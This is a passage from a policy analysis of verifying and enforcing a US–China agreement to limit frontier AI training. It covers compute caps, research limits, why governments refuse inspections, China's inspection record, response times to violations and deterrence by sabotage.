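| 2 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 3 | 10²⁷ | 10²³ | 29 |
| 4 | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 3 |

After two years, a company could legally train a model that would have required 100 times the limit when the treaty began. After three years, someone could train it in six months on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty allows outside monitored sites. After four years, training it would not need approval. If efficiency only tripled each year, reaching the first of these points would take about four years and reaching the last about eight.

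Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit they propose to become more capable, potentially much more, and they would let the parties change the limits after signing. To keep up with a tenfold yearly gain, the parties would have to lower the ban to 10²³ FLOP after one year and 10²² after two. Both governments would have to agree to each cut, and inspectors would then have to look for violations a tenth the size. Scher and colleagues also call the rate of AI progress volatile and uncertain, so the parties could not safely fix a schedule of cuts in advance.

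AI algorithms could become much more efficient. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post estimates that a human brain does about one petaFLOP per second, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have the raw capacity of at least 1.5 million brains. Estimates for the brain vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write the equivalent software, but the comparison suggests that hidden chips that look harmless today might become dangerous as algorithms improve. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this is why Plan A holds back algorithmic progress while letting the number of legal chips grow, since a covert project can copy an algorithm but not chips.

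### Limits on research

A treaty that caps training runs therefore needs some way to slow the search for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, which might include a method of training large models on scattered home computers. They describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, and would enforce them with legal prohibitions, interviews, whistleblowers and other checks on researchers.

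These checks can draw on much less evidence than a chip inspection can. A new training method may begin as a page of mathematics. Its inventor can test it in runs too small to need approval, and anyone could email the results abroad. An interviewer might learn that a researcher had stopped publishing or could not explain a year's work, but there can be innocent reasons for both.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that companies use for research, so that nobody has to judge individual ideas. Each company would log all its computing in a database, recording the type of work, the user, the model and the chip-hours. It would publish the shares going to different purposes, and an independent auditor would check them. In the paper's example, research on making AI more capable falls from about two-thirds of a company's computing to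 about a fifth, and more chips serve customers instead. In their summary of the plan, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown. With extra measures, they think the error could be kept to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all a company's computing, a company that reported using 15 per cent, the cap, could actually be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than allowed. Auditors would also have to decide which experiments count towards the cap, and some are hard to classify. For example, testing whether a model follows instructions may help make it both safer and a better product. Even a perfect audit would cover only declared chips.

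Optimists reply that ideas alone do not produce a powerful AI system. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the United Nations' scientific advisers, argues that computing power is necessary for frontier AI and that developers will rely on it more as their systems become more capable. A participant in a forum discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress also depends on large-scale computing, because some methods work, or can be shown to be useful, only in large experiments. If so, limiting chips would slow the research too, and a laboratory with a clever idea would still need chips, electricity and staff before the idea became dangerous.

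This is a strong reply for the next few years. But the 90 per cent figure is only one commenter's estimate, and the AI Futures Project still lists the effect of limiting large experiments as a question for research. Automation also weakens the reply's point about staff. If AI systems did most of the work, a project that once needed 500 informed people might need 20. With the same 1 per cent chance of each person talking in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak would fall from 99 to 18 per cent.

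Alexander accepts that the reply will hold only for a limited time. Once someone can train a dangerous model on the sort of hardware a university owns, anybody could be hiding enough hardware to do it, and an agreement that requires no trust becomes impossible. Plan A is supposed to have achieved its aim before then.

Another commenter proposed delaying that day by keeping advanced research secret and stationing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. A participant replied that both governments would then learn of any highly efficient algorithm, and either could run it without the other knowing. For the deal to survive, each would have to be so convinced of the danger that it refused to run the algorithm even though its rival might already be running it. The participant pointed out that this takes much more conviction than signing the deal.

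## Why a government might refuse the inspections

An official stationed in a foreign laboratory to watch for forbidden AI research would also learn a lot about the permitted research. Governments were refusing inspections for that reason long before AI, including some that had no violation to hide. The argument's fourth premise, that both countries would admit the monitoring an agreement requires, is therefore far from certain.

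### What inspectors learn besides compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a government can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. In the paper's model, if inspections had no side effects, they could replace trust entirely. An agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and whatever either side's ambitions.

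Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to give inspectors enough access to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their government would gain more by exploiting what they learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

A simplified calculation shows how the requirements can conflict. Inspectors deter cheating when d, the chance of timely detection, is at least G / (G + L), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and L the loss from getting caught. Suppose the agreement is worth V to the inspected government, and that inspections with a detection chance of d expose secrets worth s × d. The government will sign only if V is at least s × d, so an agreement is possible only when

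G / (G + L) ≤ V / s.

With V at 1 and s at 1.5, the government would tolerate a detection chance of up to 67 per cent. If L is 1, deterring it takes a 50 per cent chance when G is 1 and an 80 per cent chance when G is 4, so it would tolerate strong enough inspections only in the first case. A government that is more afraid of AI has a smaller G and probably a larger V, so inspectors need less access to deter it and it will tolerate more. Sincere concern therefore makes it easier to agree on inspections, even if good inspections would later make that concern unnecessary.

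The inspected government must also trust the inspecting one not to misuse what it learns, so inspections that let Washington rely less on Beijing's intentions require Beijing to trust Washington more.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had good reason to fear that weapons inspections would expose Saddam Hussein to attack. United Nations inspectors were looking for weapons of mass destruction while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but a search would have revealed how his guards protected him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at such sites. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the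 United States invaded in 2003.

A government may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Chinese leaders could have a similar reason to hide a shortage of chips. A complete inventory would also list smuggled chips, which could help American prosecutors trace the smugglers.

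A government that refuses one form of inspection will sometimes accept a narrower one. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 gave inspectors narrower access and used a factory scanner that kept the details of permitted missiles secret.

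### Where AI data centres fall

According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a technology is easier to inspect when observers can readily distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is less integrated with other military and economic activity. Inspectors need more access if the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets if the technology is used throughout the military and the economy.

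| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and modern drones: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" and expect AI to end up there. But they studied 24 weapons technologies and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors, so their forecast for AI is an extrapolation. They were also thinking of limits on military AI, which inspectors might need to verify by examining a system's inner workings.

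A cap on training runs would apply to both armed forces and companies, so inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian work. They would only have to tell training from other computing, which current probes have done on single chips. Banned uses of data centres therefore look easier to distinguish from permitted ones under a training cap than under a ban on military AI. A pacing agreement falls somewhere between, because automated research can look like ordinary customer service to inspectors.

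Data centres do worse on integration. One cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, according to Daley, who places advanced computing between missile silos and biotechnology. Governments could reduce the overlap by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from other kinds of computing, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. They estimate that either change would take one to two years. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on a similar separation, and inspectors monitored reactors and centrifuge plants thoroughly but not military bases. In an AI agreement, though, any military data centre left out of the inspections would be an obvious place to cheat.

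For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what governments do rather than what they possess, but other governments can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Washington and Beijing have started with agreements of this kind, namely their incident channel and their pledge about military decisions.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Engineers could try to reduce the access that inspectors need, but Daley warns that better monitoring can make the problem worse. Daley's example is an agreement that requires each country to declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security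 work.

A series of statements confirming only that a laboratory had complied might still reveal how often it ran experiments. Analysts could combine the statements with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. They could also store the statements, so the inspected government would have to consider what future AI systems might infer from them.

Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. In the rival country, opponents of the agreement cite this uncertainty and demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. AI speeds up the loop by extracting more information from each piece of data and by making limits on computing outdated.

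Better analysis could plausibly make a government more likely to refuse inspections, because inspectors would learn more from each piece of access. But it also lets them reach a given chance of detection with less access. Whether agreement becomes harder depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured that for AI.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Inspectors would learn whether the government had complied and as little else as possible, and the government could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. The technical body running the checks would test how much information leaked when inspectors asked many questions or combined the answers with other data. Harack (2026) is optimistic in *AI Verification* that new tools can make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

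There is little evidence so far that filtering would prevent leaks. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it "conjecture" whether filtering would work against a hostile state. A June 2026 design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring until cryptographic proofs become practical. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes another version of optical network taps, also at an early stage. No filter can stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they already know.

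The draft treaty for a halt by Scher and colleagues takes the opposite approach, requiring its technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it collects, including monitoring data and inspection results. Staff who leaked information would face criminal penalties, but that would protect each country's secrets only from outsiders. Full sharing would reassure a government that suspects the joint inspectors of hiding a violation, but alarm one that suspects its rival of using the inspections to choose targets.

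### Three inspections or seven

How much access inspectors need also depends on how much doubt a government will accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

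Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. A hypothetical example shows why science alone could not have settled the number. Suppose there were 20 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose at random which to visit. If five were secret tests, three visits would have a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one, and seven visits would have a 92 per cent chance. If only one was a test, the chances would be 15 and 35 per cent.

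With L at 1, an American who estimated the Soviet gain from cheating at 1 could have accepted three visits as enough to deter a series of five tests. An American who estimated it at 4 would have insisted on more. Neither should have expected even seven visits to deter a single test. The right number of visits therefore depended partly on what Americans thought Moscow wanted, even though inspections were supposed to make that matter less.

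Verification is adequate when it leaves no more doubt than a government is willing to accept, so deciding whether it is adequate is partly a political judgement. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents and supporters of a test ban both used real science, but opponents stressed that muffling was possible, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that got caught.

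The same argument could easily arise over AI. An opponent of an agreement would cite how much work Kimpson and colleagues hid from a power meter. A supporter would reply that far less could be hidden when inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator was under restrictions. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, likewise treats verification as both political and technical.

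Daley proposes that both countries test possible methods of cheating before their negotiating positions harden, with agreed scenarios, disclosed funding and independent replication. Scientists did similar joint work for two decades before governments used it in the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Negotiators of an AI agreement would need results much faster, and a panel that either government distrusted would not settle anything.

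### China's record of admitting inspectors

China has accepted many inspections, though mostly of a kind that would not find a covert project. According to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper by China's State Council Information Office, the country had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other country. That is roughly 25 a year since the treaty took effect in 1997. Of the 701, 508 were at civilian industrial sites.

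The convention also allows members to demand challenge inspections of one another, which were the model for those in Scher and colleagues' AI treaty. None had taken place by July 2025, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. China's chemical record is good evidence that it can host routine foreign inspections, but it does not show how Beijing would respond to a surprise request to enter a suspicious building.

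China has been more guarded about nuclear sites. In 1985 it was the only one of the five acknowledged nuclear powers that had not opened any civilian plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It then surprised delegates by offering to open some, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. All five have voluntary offer agreements, under which the state offers facilities and the agency chooses among them, as Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards* explains. Most other countries must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

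According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, the Chinese facilities on the IAEA's list in 2018 were one power reactor, one research reactor and an enrichment plant. China had more than 40 power reactors at the time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasises that in 2002 it became the first nuclear power to complete the procedures for an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access. But Hiroshima for Peace reports that China's version, like Russia's, does not provide for "complementary access" visits, which the American, British and French versions allow.

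The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, rates verification in 31 arms control agreements on features such as how deep the access goes, how independent the inspectors are and whether visits happen automatically. China's record is strongest on routine visits by independent staff. An agreement to count chips in declared commercial data centres would resemble what China already accepts, but searches for hidden chips would be a much bigger step.

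Beijing does support verification in some other areas. It hosts certified monitoring stations for the treaty banning all nuclear tests, although neither China nor the United States had ratified that treaty when the white paper appeared. It also calls for a binding verification mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has none.

### Intentions before capabilities

Beijing asks other countries to judge its nuclear forces by its intentions. Its white paper on arms control states that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and presents as the best example China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The paper says each country should decide for itself how much more to disclose, given its security situation. Rust (2025) thinks fuller openness about China's arsenal was never likely (*How Should We Read China's First White Paper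 on Arms Control*).

On nuclear weapons, Beijing considers counting arsenals less useful than openness about intentions, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that verification makes sincerity irrelevant. An American who wants to count Chinese chips instead of interpreting Chinese speeches would be asking for the kind of openness Beijing values less. The position has a military logic, since a country with a smaller arsenal may be safer if its rival does not know exactly what it has. It also gives any government that does not want inspectors a convenient reason to refuse them.

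The white paper does not extend this rule to AI. Its passage on military AI promises that China will not join an arms race and that humans will keep control of weapons, but does not mention verification. Elsewhere it backs an "internationally verifiable" ban on producing material for nuclear weapons and calls for verifiable cuts by the countries with the largest arsenals. Beijing therefore does not object to all inspections. It seems most willing to accept them where rules bind many countries or where others have more to give up. Chinese scholars can argue for a different order. Dong, for example, wants technical proof to come before political trust, but does not speak for the government.

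### Who in China would let the inspectors in

Even a Chinese government willing to accept inspections would have to decide which agency was responsible for them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 guide to the dialogue, finds that neither country has an institution with both the technical skill and the authority to act. In China, the Cyberspace Administration registers AI services and requires security assessments, the industry ministry oversees hardware standards, and the planning commission handles data-centre infrastructure. The foreign ministry would probably lead the talks, but it cannot give orders to these agencies or the army.

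The China AI Safety and Development Association, sometimes described as China's AI safety institute, is a network that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate any joint work. These members could contribute to an agreement about testing models before release, but they have no authority to open other organisations' data centres to inspectors.

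Counting chips requires less expertise than evaluating a model, so the industry ministry and the planning commission seem the most natural agencies to host it. China has built a similar system before, when it passed national laws and set up regular meetings between ministries to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. A system for AI would need to include the army if the agreement covered military data centres, and few civilian officials could compel the army to cooperate.

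Local governments could also obstruct a sincere leadership. In the 2010s, some local officials protected polluting factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials who prize a local AI company might obstruct chip inspectors in similar ways. Washington might easily mistake a false declaration by these officials for evidence that Beijing was insincere.

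### What acceptance or refusal would reveal

Accepting inspections would be evidence that Beijing intended to comply, though the strength of that evidence would depend on what the inspectors could see. Suppose American analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing plans to comply. They estimate that an honest government would accept challenge inspections 60 per cent of the time and refuse 40 per cent of the time because it had unrelated secrets to protect. They estimate that a government planning to cheat would accept 20 per cent of the time. Acceptance should then raise their estimate that Beijing plans to comply to 75 per cent, and refusal should lower it to 33 per cent.

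If inspectors could visit only declared data centres, a cheater would have little reason to refuse. If it accepted 55 per cent of the time, acceptance would raise the estimated probability of sincerity only to 52 per cent, and refusal would lower it to 47. An offer of inspections is most informative when a government with a covert project could not safely make it.

Acceptance would reveal much less about whether Chinese leaders fear AI. A government that was behind in AI but unworried about its risks might welcome inspections because they would slow the leading country. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that governments expecting deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification when domestic politics, such as a change of leader, creates uncertainty. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to missile inspections partly because they decided that their military was hiding waste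 and incompetence rather than vital secrets. They had revised their view of how much harm inspections would do, which did not require any change in what they feared.

Refusal is equally hard to interpret. Iraq resisted inspectors when it had no banned weapons, so Americans who inferred from the obstruction that it was hiding some were wrong. But Saddam had not sincerely given up such weapons, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

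A better test of a government's motives is how it responds to a less intrusive check. If Beijing rejected foreign staff in its laboratories but accepted slow network links and chip counts, fear of espionage would be a plausible explanation. If it rejected every version, including those that protected its secrets, Washington would have more reason to suspect that it did not want to be caught breaking the agreement, though Beijing might still doubt that those protections worked.

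### Washington and the American laboratories

The United States would face the same questions. During the Cold War it tended to favour inspections more than Moscow did, partly because American newspapers already published the kind of information that Americans could get about the Soviet Union only by visiting. Washington could therefore sound sincere by demanding inspections without risking much. It would risk more by demanding them for AI, because American companies own some of the most valuable secrets.

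American law already lets the president block any chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security, under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. It also concludes that an international AI inspectorate made up of American allies is more likely than one including China, partly because of worries about Chinese espionage. An inspectorate without China could not verify Chinese compliance.

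The laboratories have not promised access either. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but that is easier than letting Chinese inspectors use the resulting tools in their data centres. Even American inspectors depend on the companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main source of expertise in testing models, works with them under voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order encourages, but does not require, companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing certain models.

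Chinese observers therefore have reason to ask how sincere the Americans are. Dong argues that American talk of safety also serves to protect American firms and justify export controls, which makes its real purpose hard to identify. Americans are suspicious too. According to Asia Society, when Chinese researchers say they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, people in Washington can easily take this for an attempt to obtain American technology.

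Washington could answer such doubts by accepting inspections first. When governments negotiated the IAEA's additional protocol in the 1990s, countries without nuclear weapons pressed the United States, the protocol's strongest supporter, to accept the new rules voluntarily. The official *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* analysis records that American negotiators said the United States would do so. It later became the first nuclear power to host a complementary access visit.

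## What happens after a violation is found

If both governments admit inspectors and the inspectors find a forbidden training run, somebody still has to stop it. In January 1961, when negotiators were focused on detecting secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an essay called "After Detection—What?" He argued that even near-certain detection would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001). He had already argued in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), that the risk of detection deters only a violator who expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question*, Roberts notes that people tend to remember the question as rhetorical, although Iklé tried to answer it.

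The deterrence formula reflects this because d is the chance of timely detection, so a violation that everybody knows about but nobody responds to counts as undetected.

### Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, gave Allied inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country at any time. They carried out 33,381 inspections between 1919 and 1927, according to *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a 1992 study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). At first the Allies also backed the inspectors up. When they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1921, Germany visibly sped up its disarmament.

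Threatening to occupy the Ruhr worked better than occupying it. French and Belgian troops entered in 1923 over unpaid reparations, and Germans responded with passive resistance that suspended inspections for almost two years. A general inspection afterwards found that Germany had met 95 per cent of the terms. The Allies punished Germany for the other 5 per cent by delaying their withdrawal from the Rhineland.

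By late 1926 the Allies had lost interest in German violations. German Social Democrats told the *Manchester Guardian* that the German military had been making warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and importing them into Germany. The Soviet government confirmed the report. The Allies did nothing, and their inspectors left Germany on schedule a few weeks later. Britain and France had just made peace with Germany in the Locarno Pact, and a possible German alliance with Moscow worried them more than the violations did.

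*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles with violations by the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. Fear of discovery prevented none of the four, and only the Soviet case, an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, ended peacefully. The Soviets had expected the Americans to spot the radar and assumed the response would be tolerable, but Washington insisted for more than six years that they dismantle it. In the other three cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. The study covers only cases of cheating, so it cannot show how often fear of a response keeps governments honest, but it does show that enforcers often stop pressing for compliance before violators give in.

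### How long a response takes

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk could still be dismantled six years after the United States discovered it. A forbidden AI model would be harder to eliminate, because a finished model is a file that engineers could copy onto a portable drive before anyone reached the building. If they did, bombing the data centre would destroy the chips but not the copied model.

A late response would still help, because running thousands of copies of a model also takes a lot of chips. But the cheater could try to run the model in a declared data centre, and inspectors would catch that only if they could tell which model was running there.

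The other side therefore has to notice that something is wrong, confirm it, decide what to do and act before the run ends. The two sets of times below are assumptions, one for an alert government with a plan and the other for a government that argues about the evidence.

| Step | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days | 150 days |
| Confirm | 7 days | 60 days |
| Decide | 7 days | 60 days |
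| Act, until the action takes effect | 14 days | 90 days |
| Total | 58 days | 360 days |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. Dividing by the number of chips gives the time available.

| H100s in the covert project | Length of the run | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 19 months | In time | In time |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | In time | Too late |
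| 30,000 | 3 months | In time | Too late |
| 100,000 | 1 month | Too late | Too late |

The quick response fails against a covert project with more than about 50,000 chips, and the slow response fails against one with more than about 8,000. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is 80 times the slow response's threshold. For a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, the thresholds fall to about 500 chips for the quick response and 80 for the slow one.

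Better sensors would shorten only the first two steps. In the slow case, deciding and acting alone take 150 days, so a cheater with 20,000 chips would finish even if inspectors noticed and confirmed the violation on the first day.

Governments can also detect a violation before the run begins, because diverting chips, connecting power and recruiting staff all take time. Each month of warning gives them another month to respond. A single completed run may not be decisive either. A covert project under Plan A would advance slowly enough for even a slow government to respond, though governments would have the least time under a halt.

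### What makes a penalty credible

The simplest penalty is for the other parties to resume development. Iklé called such measures "restorative" because they only bring back the situation that would have existed without a treaty. He expected them to deter poorly, since a cheater gets ahead if it escapes notice and is no worse off than it would have been without the treaty if it gets caught.

In an AI agreement, the loss from discovery, L, would then be small for a government that had never much minded the race.

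A government might also hesitate to carry out a threat to resume development. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The more a government fears superintelligence, the less reason its rival has to believe that it would resume development. Sincere American concern would make Washington more likely to keep an agreement but less able to enforce it with this threat.

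Iklé preferred punishments that left the violator worse off than if it had never signed. After a violation, he wanted the injured country to spend more on its military than it otherwise would have, and he admitted that this required accepting the expense and a sharper arms race. The equivalent for AI would be a crash programme, which would increase the danger the agreement was supposed to reduce.

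Sanctions don't have that drawback. But Iklé thought they would affect cautious violators more than bold ones, and that the injured country might decide its other dealings with the violator mattered more than punishing it. Britain and France decided much the same in 1926. Still, according to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in moving North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s, but North Korea later built and tested nuclear weapons.

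Cutting off chips would target the violation more directly. ChinaTalk estimates that roughly a third of China's computing power is rented from data centres abroad, and Washington could press their owners to end the contracts quickly. Washington has less leverage over chip sales, because it already restricts the best chips and China makes many of its own. To gain more, it would have to sell China more chips while China complied, and China would still have those chips if the agreement failed.

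Most of these penalties require help from allies, who need evidence before they will join. Roberts recounts that many friendly governments came to doubt American accusations after the Reagan administration failed to prove that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used "Yellow Rain", an alleged toxic weapon, in Asia. The Clinton administration had similar trouble justifying its bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. An unusual pattern in power meter readings would be harder to explain to the public than the evidence in either of those cases. Roberts adds that some governments may find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in the punishment.

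### Penalties in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues try to settle the procedure in advance. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's executive council then ordered a challenge inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. These deadlines add up to about a week, roughly the time the quick response allows for confirmation.

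However, the council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. As drafted, either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. That removes the veto, but both superpowers would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on who enters their most sensitive buildings.

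If the council in Scher and colleagues' draft finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A country with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may take such action itself, and the council reviews it afterwards. Washington could therefore respond even if Beijing had vetoed an inspection, but it would be resorting to sabotage over a suspicion that the inspection might have resolved.

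The treaty describes force as a last resort. Whoever uses it must publish the reason and the conditions for stopping, and may not try to change a regime or annex territory. Other parties promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. It is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed government keeping that promise after missiles hit its data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. None of these attacks targeted a nuclear power, and Koch and colleagues judge the 1998 bombing counterproductive.

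### Deterrence by sabotage

States might threaten sabotage even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a country sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is feasible because leading AI projects need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most laboratories have lax security. Governments would agree on increasingly severe steps and talk regularly about what would trigger them. They would also avoid hardening their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout.

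In an AI agreement, sanctions would raise L by increasing the penalty for getting caught, while sabotage that stops a run before it ends would raise d by denying the violator what it hoped to gain. Sabotage would also shorten the last step of the timeline, perhaps to days, if the attackers had prepared.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival sabotage it, so it might as well try. In the formula, L is then close to zero, and a threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage is almost certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because protecting a project against attack diverts money from research and because a state that ignores a series of warnings reveals its intentions. Their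 reply is a reasonable argument that the threat can slow a rival, but it concedes much of the objection about deterrence.

The threat of sabotage may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that an attack would achieve much, since the victim could rebuild the data centre or resume training elsewhere. And AI improves in small steps, none as unmistakable as a missile launch.

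Hendrycks and Khoja propose a definite trigger, the point at which AI systems conduct AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis, one of the draft treaty's authors, fears that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. The quick response of 58 days would be fast enough if they are right, but not if Abecassis is. In either case, a rival would have to detect the trigger, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) contends that this is harder than the scheme's inventors admit. Without inspections, MAIM relies on spies to find a violation and saboteurs to stop it.

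Some of the critics would rather make violations less damaging. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, so that neither side expects to gain as much from reaching AGI first. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would lose less from being deceived, so it could accept weaker verification. Resilience would offer less protection against a model that nobody could control.

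### Leaving lawfully

A government can also get what it wants without cheating. It could comply for several years, build chip factories and power stations, and then withdraw. Inspectors would see the construction but correctly report that nobody had broken the agreement.

The draft treaty allows a country to leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it can still face protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit this is difficult in practice. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

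A country determined to leave might expel the inspectors and keep its chips. China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which could in principle complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days, although engineers might first need weeks to rewire clusters that the treaty had kept apart. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen this breakout time to a decade or more, but they decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI.

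Some intermediate options would make withdrawal much less attractive. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its chips, or chips could require regular approval from both governments to keep working. The parties could also put their main data centres in third countries. But these options would also give a rival the power to switch off AI that hospitals and banks might depend on. A government would have to trust that rival a great deal, or greatly fear superintelligence, to agree.

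### The American lead as insurance

Without such switches, the main protection against one side lawfully leaving is the other side's ability to restart and win. In August 2026, IFP estimated that the United States had about ten times China's computing power and was about eight months ahead in capability. IFP wants to extend that lead with tighter controls on chip-making equipment, better protection of American models against copying, and more power stations and data centres at home, partly to give Washington more time and leverage.

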